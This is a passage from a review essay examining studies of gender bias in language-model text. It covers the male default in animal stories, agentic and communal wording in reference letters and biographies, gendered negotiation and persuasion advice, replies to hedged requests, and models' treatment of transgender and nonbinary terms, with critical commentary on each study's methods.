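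### Animals called "it"

*Neutrality Bites* tested stories about talking animals, which give a model few clues about gender, and found that models rarely made them female. The researchers asked six models to finish, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. They used seven animals, four destinations and several temperatures, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. The animal was "he" in 40.6 percent of the stories and "she" in 2.2 percent. In the other 57.2 percent, it had a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", or no pronoun.

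People also tend to make such characters male. This habit of treating a character as male when nothing indicates a gender, known as the male default, is much older than chatbots. For The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), about 1,300 people completed nearly the same story, and 39.8 percent of their animals were male and 13.4 percent female, although more women than men took part. Of the more than 800 animals the project examined in about 300 popular picture books, 66.1 percent were male and 31.3 percent female.

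Whether the models default to men more strongly than people do depends partly on how one counts the stories without a gender. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% | 26.4 points |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% | 8.3 points |
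| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% | 37.4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% | 63.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% | 61.0 points |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% | 27.7 points |

Female animals appear in a far smaller share of every model's stories than of people's. Among animals given a gender, 22 percent are female in OLMo 3's stories, close to the 25 percent in people's, but only 3 percent are in GPT-5.1's. The gap between male and female animals is smaller in OLMo 3's stories than in people's, because OLMo 3 so rarely gives an animal any gender. Mistral Medium's gap is almost the same as people's, although only nine of its 4,200 stories had a female animal, all of them cats.

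The right measure depends on the question. For a parent who wants heroines in bedtime stories, the share of all stories matters, including neutral ones, since those have no heroine either. Finding out which gender a model uses more often when it specifies one requires leaving the neutral stories out. The difference in percentage points is the least useful of the three here, since a model can reduce it just by avoiding pronouns.

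The human participants completed only the version in which the animal goes to a river. In the models' river stories, 31.6 percent of the animals were male and 2.8 percent female, both lower than the human shares. The gap between male and female is about 29 percentage points, compared with 26 for people, so by this measure the models hardly amplify the male default. They amplify it considerably when measured by ratio, because they wrote 11 males for every female and people wrote three.

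The models also left out gender most often for the animals that picture books tend to make female. In the picture books, birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male. In the river stories, the models gave no gender to 98.7 percent of birds and 88.6 percent of cats, compared with 64.2 and 52.7 percent in the human responses. For dogs, which are usually male in the books, the models avoided gender less often than people did (35.9 against 43.3 percent). Readers may then refer to the animals without a gender as male, as parents reading aloud have done.

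The destination made little difference. The researchers included a kitchen because of its association with women, but only 1.8 percent of the animals that went there were female. Temperature hardly mattered either, so the usual sampling settings probably don't explain why so few of the animals were female.

The researchers suspect that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher, calls this a hypothesis in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), because outsiders can't see how companies train most of these models. The study's design gives some reason to doubt it, since the team chose animals partly because it expected developers to have no safeguards for them. A habit of avoiding gender could have spread from stories about people, but "they", the usual neutral pronoun for a person, almost never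 appears, and "it" is ordinary English for an animal. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 also used less neutral wording than GPT-4o and far more male characters. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly on OLMo 3, because its versions from before and during post-training are public.

### Why the studies disagree

When a prompt asks for a children's story without describing the characters, language models usually use more male words than female ones. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* includes 28,668 stories written from a prompt that asked only for something simple that a child could understand. In four of the five models, about 69 to 73 percent of the gendered words and names were male. The fifth, a small DeepSeek model, was close to even, but human readers also rated it lowest for quality.

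The researchers calculated these percentages by counting gendered words throughout each story, so they reflect minor characters as well as protagonists. In other prompts, personality traits that people associate with women tended to reduce the male share, as did positive traits in general.

Because GPT-4o took part in all four of these experiments, the tasks can be compared with the model held roughly constant:

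| What GPT-4o had to produce | How researchers determined gender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The opening of a story about a person with a given job | The main character's name | Men's share 19 points below labour statistics |
| The imagined writer of a child's sentence | The gender it stated | About 61% girls, for equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences |
| A simple children's story | All gendered words and names | About 72% male |
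| Up to three sentences about a talking animal | Pronouns for the animal | 40% male, 3% female, 57% neither |

The studies may have used different versions or settings of GPT-4o, but their results differ too much to say that the model generally favours women or men. OLMo 3 is also inconsistent. When the prompt gave a person's job, it wrote about women more often than the labour statistics would predict, but its male animals outnumbered its female ones by more than three to one.

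Stating a character's job seems to make a large difference. Researchers have tested models on doctors and nurses for years, which has given developers good reason to work on stories about them, while few people have complained about gender in animal stories. Some of the contrast could also come from human writing, without any intervention by developers. *Neutrality Bites* cites research showing that female human characters became better represented in children's books over the twentieth century, while female animals did not. A model that had learned from such books might well write more women than female animals.

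The request for a full name also matters, because a model can seldom name a character without implying a gender. A program that infers gender from names would classify Sarah Whitfield as a woman, for example. The prompt in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* therefore leaves almost no room for the neutral wording that dominates the animal stories, where a model can easily write three sentences about a pig without giving it a gender. To separate the effects of jobs, names and species, a researcher could ask for stories about a human doctor and a bear who is a doctor, with and without a request for a name.

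Counting gender by pronouns can also produce different results from counting it by names in the same text. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9 percent of their narratives about people of a stated gender were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. A program that looked only for "he" and "she" would have classified all of these as having no gender. The researchers instead used a language model to infer gender from names, titles and pronouns together, and it identified the stated gender 90.5 percent of the time. Errors of this size could noticeably change the percentages, but not enough to make female dogs, which were nearly absent, outnumber male dogs.

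The studies also use different standards for comparison. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* compares its characters with the workforce and with people's ratings of jobs, the children's-story study compares the balance of male and female words with an even split, and *Neutrality Bites* compares model output with people's answers to nearly the same prompt.

Models also differ from one another on identical prompts. About one in five of the animals to which OLMo 3 gave a gender were female, compared with roughly one in 130 for Mistral Medium. All of these experiments used English. The scripts that Kazemi and colleagues collected were far more male in Hindi than in English, so a surplus of women in English stories is a poor guide to what models will write in Hindi.

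## How women and men are described and advised

A model can write about women and men equally often and still portray them differently. In fifty stories about female engineers and fifty about male engineers, the women might mostly encourage their colleagues while the men design bridges. Adding more women can even make an unequal portrayal more common. If a model calls half of its female engineers "inspiring" and almost none of its male ones, raising the number of women among 100 engineers from 20 to 60 would raise the number of women called inspiring from 10 to 30.

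### Agency and communion

Much of the research on portrayal contrasts *agency*, which stereotypes link with men, and *communion* (or communality), which they link with women. Agency includes speaking assertively, influencing others and starting tasks. Communion includes caring about other people's welfare, helping them, accepting their direction and maintaining relationships. Both kinds of description are positive, so a program that only scores how positive a text is will miss the difference between "a natural leader" and "a joy to work with", which an employer looking for a manager may well notice. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which agentic language generally made candidates seem more hirable.

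Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write reference letters for two 22-year-old students at the same university, a woman named Kelly and a man named Joseph. Kelly's letter praised her interpersonal skills and described her as well liked, while Joseph's described him as a natural leader and a role model. Because one pair of letters is weak evidence, the researchers also made female and male versions of Wikipedia biographies by swapping names and pronouns. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, a smaller model, wrote 4,228. With both models, the men's letters had a significantly larger share of agentic sentences, such as those describing leadership.

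The paper reports test statistics of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. These statistics grow with the number of letters, so they don't directly measure the size of the difference. If half of the letters were about women, each statistic corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen letter for a man would then be more agentic than a randomly chosen letter for a woman about 57 or 58 percent of the time, so the letters fit the stereotype on average, but many individual letters did not. Some word choices also ran against the stereotype. The ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for men included "humble" and "kind", and the ten most typical nouns for women included "trailblazer".

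Both models invented details that were not in the biographies. The invented sentences about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole, and Wan and colleagues conclude that invention amplifies the bias. Their results for men cast doubt on this conclusion for agency. When they tested whether the invented sentences about men were more agentic than the men's letters, they got a p-value of 1.00, which suggests that these sentences were less agentic too. The models may have made up friendly, bland details for both men and women.

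Another problem is that the classifier labels each sentence as either agentic or communal. A person can be both ambitious and kind, but a letter with three sentences about ambition will look less agentic if the writer adds three about kindness. Studies that score the two qualities separately avoid this problem.

### Descriptions when the prompt names no gender

Wan and colleagues told the models each candidate's gender, but most users who ask for a story about a doctor don't specify one. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) also left gender unspecified. They used separate prompts to ask GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for a "persona" and a biography-style description for each of 63 occupations. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

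For each occupation and prompt, the researchers generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men. This took about 1,000 texts on average because the models wrote about one gender much more often than the other. They left out occupations in which either gender made up less than 10 percent. A program counted pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." to sort the texts by gender.

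Next, the researchers looked for words that distinguished the women's texts from the men's. They compared each word's log-odds in the two sets, using its frequency in English and in the generated text to keep rare words from producing extreme results. They kept a word if the difference was at least 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. In GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers, the words associated with women included "empowered" and "young", and those associated with men included "startup" and "technical".

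With thousands of words to test, some will pass this threshold by luck. Mickel and colleagues therefore checked the words against a second collection of texts, for which the prompt did specify a woman or a man. If the differences in the first collection were accidental, they should not resemble those in the second. The researchers measured resemblance by distances in a word embedding. For a set of words *C* and a comparison set *T*, they found the nearest word in *T* to each word in *C* and averaged the distances:

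CH(*C*, *T*) = (1/|*C*|) × Σ min *d*(*c*, *t*)

The sum covers every word *c* in *C*, and the minimum is over the words *t* in *T*. The final score is the distance to the words for specified women minus the distance to the words for specified men:

Δ = CH(*C*, *T*𝒻) − CH(*C*, *T*ₘ)

If the words for female engineers in the first collection have an average distance of 0.50 from the words for specified women and 0.58 from those for specified men, the score is −0.08. The negative score means the words for female engineers are closer to those for specified women.

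When prompts left gender unspecified, the words models used for women were closer to those used for specified women, and the words for men to those for specified men, in every occupation and model with enough data. A model writing about a doctor without any instruction about gender therefore changes more than the pronouns, and its biographies of women and men differ in much the same way as when a user asks for a woman or a man. The resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. Embeddings contain gender associations of their own, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found, so two words could be close partly because both occur in writing about women. This could exaggerate the resemblance but is unlikely to explain a pattern that holds in every case.

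The score shows that the descriptions differ consistently, but not whether the differences are stereotypes. To find out, Mickel and colleagues grouped the distinguishing words by meaning and selected 30 groups that appeared in at least three occupations for each model and were at least 50 percent more common for one gender. Most were more common for women, including groups containing "empathy", "passion", "yoga", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate". One of the few that were more common for men contained "sports" and "basketball". Another group contained "woman" and "female" and had no male equivalent. Linguists call this *markedness*. Writers tend to mention whatever differs from an assumed default, and the default person in English is a man.

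Empathy fits the communal stereotype well, but awards are closer to agency. Mickel and colleagues consider this praise harmful too, because stories of inspiring, prizewinning women suggest that success depends on individual effort and draw attention away from the barriers women face. Counting words can't show whether they are right. A simpler explanation for the awards is that texts about female engineers are often profiles of pioneers or prizewinners, so a model may have learned that a female engineer in a text is probably notable. Similarly, captions specify a mechanic's gender mostly when she is a woman.

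If that explanation is right, the biographies reflect published profiles. The study can't test this because it compares the models' texts only with one another, not with human writing. It is strong evidence that these models described women and men differently without being asked to, but it doesn't show whether they exaggerated the differences that appear in what people write.

### A chatbot told to sound masculine or feminine

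A statistical test may detect differences in wording that a reader doesn't notice. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) studied what people notice. In October 2026, 1,060 American adults each had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A hidden instruction set how masculine or feminine the model's language should be, from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"), without examples of either. The chats were about sport, relationships, commuting or nothing in particular. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system. After each chat, they rated how masculine or feminine it had seemed on the same scale and explained why.

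| Instruction to the model | Mean rating (0 = very masculine, 6 = very feminine) |
|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 |
| 3, neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 |

The models could evidently produce cues that people recognise. In the feminine chats, they wrote longer replies, used interjections such as "aww" and "oooh", and called people "sweetie" or "darling". In the masculine chats, their replies were shorter and more direct. Participants described the feminine style as warm or cheerful but sometimes annoying or infantilising, and the masculine style as logical but sometimes blunt or rude. These examples come from selected transcripts, and Fadaei and colleagues did not count how often each cue occurred.

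The mean ratings are much closer to the middle of the scale than the instructions were. This is partly because a participant who disagrees with a "very masculine" instruction can only give a higher number. Individual ratings also varied a lot. A mean of 1.76 could come from general agreement that a chat was moderately masculine, or from some participants finding it very masculine and others not masculine at all.

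Chatbots instructed to sound neither masculine nor feminine received a mean rating of 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the neutral 3. The difference is small but more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. It fits the male default, and participants may have read some of the masculinity into the chats, since earlier research found that people are more likely to perceive ChatGPT as male than as female. Women rated these chats as slightly more masculine than men did, but that difference was only just significant. The experiment didn't include chats without any instruction about gender, so 2.73 doesn't measure how these chatbots normally come across.

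Some participants used a gender stereotype and then questioned it, which shows that people can recognise a stereotype without believing it. One treated an interest in football as a sign of masculinity but added, "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". Another chose the midpoint of the scale because both men and women can enjoy basketball.

The experiment suits Butler's theory of gender performativity unusually well because a chatbot has no body and no upbringing as a girl or a boy. Participants could rely only on its words, the topic and their own expectations. However, the researchers had asked for masculine and feminine language, so the stereotypes in the output are unsurprising. The results show which stereotypes the models had learned to produce on request, while *More of the Same* shows some that appear without a request.

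### From description to advice

When a model advises a woman to ask for flexible hours, it goes further than when it mentions her empathy in a biography, because it recommends how she should act. One such piece of advice may be sensible and contain no opinion about women. Researchers can see a prescriptive norm only when they compare thousands of answers and find that women and men with the same qualifications get different recommendations. Asking a model openly what women ought to do could easily miss this norm.

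Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, made such a comparison for job negotiations. In an exploratory first experiment, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for advice, based on those of professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach. The requests differed only in the candidate's stated gender, age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men than for women.

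The answers also suggested other things to negotiate. Retirement and health benefits came up about equally often for women and men. Advice to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 percent of the mentions of stock options and other equity. These percentages don't show how common each suggestion was. The women's share for childcare support would be 80 percent even if it appeared in only 8 answers to women and 2 to men.

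For the second experiment, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 80,000 requests, split equally among Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The requests indicated gender only through a first name and pronouns. Each model had to recommend a target salary and a salary range, then rank 25 negotiable terms taken from the first experiment.

All four models recommended higher salaries for men than for women. The average gap was $5,820, but it ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so Born and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the direction of the gap than on its average size. The gaps were 0.14 to 0.56 times the standard deviation of the answers. The recommended salary ranges were also wider for men, by $919 to $6,892. The researchers interpret this as greater flexibility, though part of the difference may come from men's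 higher target salaries, since a range of plus or minus 10 percent is wider around a larger salary.

The rankings differed in a familiar way, and the table shows the largest differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women than for men.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or equity | 0.61 |
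| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increase | 0.75 |

If remote work is among the top five terms in 20 percent of the lists for men, and the odds are 2.32 times as high for women, it will be in the top five in about 37 percent of the lists for women.

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and fourteen for men, and only wellness programs showed no significant difference. The result is less sweeping than it sounds, because one term can rise in a ranking only if others fall. Some of the fourteen may have ranked higher for men just because remote work and parental leave ranked lower. Also, with 80,000 lists, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

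Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (the rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.71). With only 25 terms, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.86, but the rankings in all four models clearly follow traditional gender roles to some extent.

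The word "reinforces" in the title is stronger than the experiments support, because no one in either experiment received the advice or negotiated. Born and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they point out that expectations before a negotiation are known to influence the result, which makes an effect plausible. But a user might ignore the advice or ask other people. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) goes further than the paper by suggesting that AI may be "shortchanging" American women in negotiations.

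The study shows that the models' advice reflected American beliefs about breadwinners and caregivers, at least in the terms it favoured for women and for men. It doesn't show whether the models amplified those beliefs, because the researchers didn't give the same requests to human career advisers. Those advisers might differentiate between women and men less than the models do, or much more.

### Messages to women and requests from women

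The negotiation experiments varied the gender of the person seeking advice, but the recipient's gender can also matter when a user is writing to someone else. For *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for short persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and changed only whether the coworker was "female" or "male". They used 150 requests of this kind and another 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience.

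In one example, Llama 3.3 wrote to a sibling about learning a language together. The version for a brother described this as something that could be a "game-changer" for their careers, while the version for a sister described it as quality time together. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the two versions of each text in 19 respects on a scale from −3 to 3. It judged every pair in both orders so that any preference for the first text would cancel out. Across the models, texts for women tended to be more communal, affectionate and polite and to appeal more to emotion, while texts for men tended to be more agentic and direct and to rely more on reasons.

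A model that judges texts for gender stereotypes could have learned the same stereotypes, so Pauli and colleagues checked its scores. The pattern hardly changed when they replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones. A judge model from a different company produced similar results, and human readers saw the same broad contrast in Llama 3.3's texts. The pattern also persisted when GPT-5-mini replied in 15 other languages, although the instructions stayed in English. The political results cover fewer models because GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 often refused to write arguments for a female or male audience.

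Few people would write "my female coworker" when asking for help with a lunch shift. The extra word might reasonably lead a model to treat the coworker's gender as relevant to the request, so the effect could be smaller with an ordinary name. The study also didn't test whether the messages persuade anyone. If women respond better to emotional appeals, the models might be giving useful advice based on an average. Otherwise, they are giving users a stereotype about how to talk to women.

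A user's writing style can also affect the answer. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, used 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two versions, one with more and one with fewer of the features that earlier research associates with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models.

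Requests with more of these features tended to produce plainer replies, with shorter words and a lower reading grade. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for formality after such requests and 63.1 after the others. For job applications, the scores were 66.0 and 67.7. The paper's abstract also describes the replies as shorter, but few of the comparisons show a significant difference in length. Effects were weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. Plainer replies are not necessarily worse, since shorter words would improve many work emails.

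It's less clear that the models were responding to gender, because they may have been matching the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this explanation because the formality of a request explained only 3.7 percent of the variation in the formality of the emails. In Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, Van Koevering says that mirroring accounted for at most a third of the variation, even in the strongest case. But both figures are shares of the variation among all replies, most of which comes from what each user wanted, so they don't show how much of the gap between the two versions comes from mirroring. The two sets of requests differed by about 15 points in formality and the emails by about 3, so a model that copied a fifth of the difference would produce the whole gap.

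The study's other results also suggest that the models respond to style. When the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name, the name made almost no difference. Names did change the advice in Born and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a salary recommendation, unlike a meeting request, is about the person. Inside a small Llama model, a simple classifier could identify the style of a request with 98.8 percent accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7 percent. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. A simpler interpretation is that models respond to hedging regardless of the writer's gender.

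Women could still be worse off. If they hedge more than men and models give plainer replies to people who hedge, women will get plainer replies on average, even from a model that has no information about their gender. The size of this effect in ordinary use is uncertain because the rewritten requests were rather extreme. The hedged email requests averaged nine hedges each, compared with about three in the other style, and human raters found them less realistic (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5). Some replies also opened with conversational remarks to the user before the email, which may have lowered their formality scores.

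The evidence that colleagues would think less of the writer is thin. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 105 pairs of documents, all written by GPT-4. It rated the writer of the less hedged version more competent in 25 pairs, rated the other writer more competent in 11, and called 67 a tie. Van Koevering told Dunham that the AI judge chose the male-style version "most of the time", but for competence this is true only if the ties are excluded.

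### When is different advice justified?

A chatbot can reasonably give a woman and a man different advice when their circumstances differ. Someone who is about to give birth needs time to recover, so giving her the same advice about leave as the chatbot would give her husband would be unhelpful. But Born and colleagues' prompts didn't mention children, health or what the candidate wanted, so the models could at most have been responding to average differences between women and men.

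Born and colleagues consider the possibility that women, on average, value flexible work more than men do, in which case the models would be predicting preferences. They respond that applying a group's average to a person who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is what economists call *statistical discrimination*, whether or not the average is right. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances. In research they cite, the gap between women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms narrowed when people could see the long-run drawbacks of those terms. A model that learns the present average might therefore help preserve it.

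The first answer is strong because guessing from gender works badly. Suppose 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men would choose remote work over a higher salary. A model that recommends remote work to every woman and a higher salary to every man will be wrong for 40 percent of each group. It could do much better by asking one question or by giving everyone both options. The second answer is less decisive. Almost all preferences depend on circumstances, and an adviser hardly respects a woman by overruling what she says she wants on the grounds that society may have shaped it.

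The salary gap is harder to defend. Advising women to aim for a lower salary helps them only if they want less money for the same job or if employers would reject them for asking for more. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Koenig describes penalties for breaking prescriptive norms, such as the one against dominance in women. In Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025), Angela Tran, an account executive, says she runs her emails through AI to avoid seeming "too pushy". Susannah Shattuck, who works at an AI company, says Claude nearly always advises her to negotiate harder.

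A chatbot that softens Tran's emails may protect her from a real penalty, but it also helps her follow the norm that causes the penalty. Advice that responds to a woman's circumstances can therefore also enforce a norm when those circumstances include other people's prejudice. The fairest approach is probably to tell Tran about the risk and let her decide, rather than make the decision for her by silently lowering her salary target.

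To separate the two explanations, a study would have to vary gender and circumstances independently. The table gives an invented example of how often each of two models recommends asking about parental leave when answering requests for negotiation advice. The parent in the second row is adopting, so nobody has to recover from a birth.

| What the user reveals | Model A, women | Model A, men | Model B, women | Model B, men |
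|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| About to adopt a baby | 90% | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Doesn't want children | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Born and colleagues' design covers only the first row, where the models look identical. Model A uses gender as a substitute for missing information and stops once the user supplies the facts. Model B keeps recommending leave to women who have no use for it and doesn't suggest it to many fathers who could use it. Model B's behavior is much better evidence of a norm, and it affects men as well as women.

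The study would also need a survey of women and men in the same circumstances, to find out whether and how much their preferences differ. If 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men with no stated plans care about parental leave, Model A's 20-point gap in the first row is twice the real one.

Even when circumstances are equal, a gap in the advice might reflect how employers treat women. To test this, researchers could randomly assign real job seekers, regardless of gender, to receive the advice a model writes for women or the advice it writes for men, and follow them through their negotiations. If women got better results with the women's version and men with the men's, the tailored advice would be helping both groups. If everyone did better with the men's version, the women's version would be putting women at a disadvantage.

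The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a better result. Someone who gets a smaller salary and two days a week at home may be entirely satisfied, but a trial that measured only pay would count that as a failure. The researchers should therefore ask participants what they want before showing them any advice, and again about a year later.

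## Gender categories: the binary, sex, and people outside it

A researcher who counts the women and men in a set of stories assumes that each character is one or the other. Text can also convey norms about which genders exist and whether a person's body determines their gender. A school form with one box for "boy" and one for "girl" conveys that there are only two genders, without describing boys or girls. A narrator who hears a low voice behind a door and concludes that the speaker must be a man conveys that the body determines gender.

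Transgender people's gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, while cisgender people's gender matches it. Nonbinary people are not simply men or women. The expectation that everyone is a man or a woman is a descriptive norm, and the expectation that everyone should live as the one that matches their body is a prescriptive norm. A single story that uses only "he" and "she" is little evidence of either norm, because most people are men or women.

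### Gender performativity

Many people assume that a boy's walk, clothes and voice express a gender that he already has. Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity reverses the order. Butler (1988), in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, starts from Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Bodies differ, but the differences don't fix what being a woman or a man means in a society. That meaning has a history.
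2. There is no inner essence of womanhood or manhood for people's acts to express.
3. The acts themselves (gestures, ways of moving and dressing), repeated in a recognisable style, therefore create the idea of gender. Without them there would be no gender.
4. No performance of gender is truer than another, since nothing existed beforehand to compare it with.
5. Repetition hides all this, because performers and onlookers come to believe that gender is natural.
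6. Since gender depends on repetition, people can change it by repeating the acts differently.

None of this makes gender a free choice. Butler compares it to a script already in use before any particular actor arrived, and stresses that people who perform it wrongly get punished. People may applaud a cross-dressed performer on stage but react with fear or rage to the same person sitting next to them on a bus.

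The second step of Butler's argument is the weakest. Repetition and punishment show that societies regulate gender, but they would look much the same if people had an inner sense of their gender and learned the approved ways of showing it. Many transgender people describe such a sense persisting through years of performing a different gender. Butler could answer that this sense has social origins, but the essay asserts this more than it demonstrates it.

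Butler's 1988 essay is mainly about bodies, which a language model lacks. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of gendered words in fiction, describes how Butler later extended the argument to language, so that words such as "man" and "woman" also get their meaning partly from repeated use. A model can take part in that repetition even though it has no gender to express, because on Butler's view people's acts don't express a prior gender either. If a model writes ten thousand stories in which everyone with a beard is "he", readers will see that pairing more often.

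Unlike a person, a chatbot risks no punishment for how it performs gender, and most of the gender in its text belongs to characters. More importantly, the repetitions sustain a norm only if people believe or act on them, so Butler's theory explains how generated text could help maintain gender categories but doesn't show that it does.

### Two categories in most of the research

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, examined 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. About 90 percent used methods that allowed for only women and men. The share was 93.6 percent (118 of 126) in the first group, which they collected in 2020, and 82 percent (41 of 50) in the second, a random sample from 2020 and 2021. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, give "over 93%" for all 176 papers, but that figure applies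 only to the first group. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) separately reviewed 304 papers and also found that most treated gender as binary.

About half of the papers Devinney and colleagues read never explained what they meant by gender. Between a fifth and a third acknowledged that gender isn't binary but still used a binary method, sometimes for practical reasons. A program can easily count "he" and "she", but singular "they" is harder to count because "they" often refers to several people. Devinney and colleagues had this problem in an earlier project on news articles, where their category for people who were neither men nor women filled up with mixed groups, and they had to collect other texts to find nonbinary people.

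Researchers can still get a useful count of women and men when they code gender as binary. If two nurses in a hundred stories are nonbinary, leaving them out hardly changes the women's share. But researchers then can't tell from the count whether the model ever writes about nonbinary people. Calado writes in *Some Myths About Bias* that researchers also tend to treat gender bias as zero-sum. Some scores are zero-sum by construction. When a researcher rescales the probabilities of male and female words to sum to one, any increase in one lowers the other by the same amount.

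### "The person who has testosterone is"

In the Oxford study, Hafner and colleagues tested the categories directly on 16 models: four versions each of GPT-2, T5 and Llama, two of RoBERTa and two from Mistral. The models ranged from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave each model phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is", using five typically male characteristics and five typically female ones. They recorded the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous people in North America.

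After every phrase, each model gave its highest probability to either "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama model and the larger Mistral model (Mixtral) matched men with male characteristics and women with female ones all ten times. The largest models in the other three families did so in most cases.

A model may have learned that a word applies to people and still give it a low probability. As a baseline, Hafner and colleagues measured the probabilities of 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse", after the same phrases. T5-3B consistently gave all five of the less common gender terms a lower probability than the median noun. Mixtral did the same with "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The researchers suggest that T5-3B may not have learned that such terms refer to people.

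The baseline can't quite establish that, because it doesn't account for how rare a word is. Suppose a model gives "courthouse" a probability of one in a million after any phrase. It gives "genderfluid" one in ten million after "The person is" and one in ten billion after "The table is". The model has learned that "genderfluid" suits people better than tables, yet the word falls below the baseline. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), which reports high bias scores for transgender and nonbinary identities in Dutch models, also warns that differences in word frequency can distort such scores.

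The finding about larger models has a similar problem. Hafner and colleagues compared the log probabilities of conventional pairings, such as testosterone with "a man", with those of all other pairings. Every model favoured the conventional ones, and the score for this preference rose from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Its rank correlation with model size was 0.89. Larger models in the sample tend to be newer, but the largest model in each family scored higher than the smallest, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, 50 of the 60 unconventional pairings involve the five less common terms. A model could therefore score high because it seldom uses "genderfluid" about anyone, even if mentioning testosterone made no difference.

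Another of their measures avoids this by comparing the same word after two matched phrases:

log P(*g* | female characteristic) − log P(*g* | male characteristic)

If "a man" has a probability of 0.02 after testosterone and 0.005 after estrogen, the result is ln(0.005/0.02), or about −1.4. A word's overall rarity doesn't affect the result, because it lowers both probabilities equally. By this measure, too, larger models linked "a man" with male characteristics and "a woman" with female ones more consistently, so the finding about size probably holds for those two terms. The other five terms showed no consistent pattern in the larger models.

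### Links to illness

The researchers also gave the models phrases such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and measured the probabilities of 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses. They compared these with the probabilities for the same phrase about "a man". The transgender and nonbinary terms consistently raised the probabilities of mental illnesses relative to physical ones. "A woman" had this effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times.

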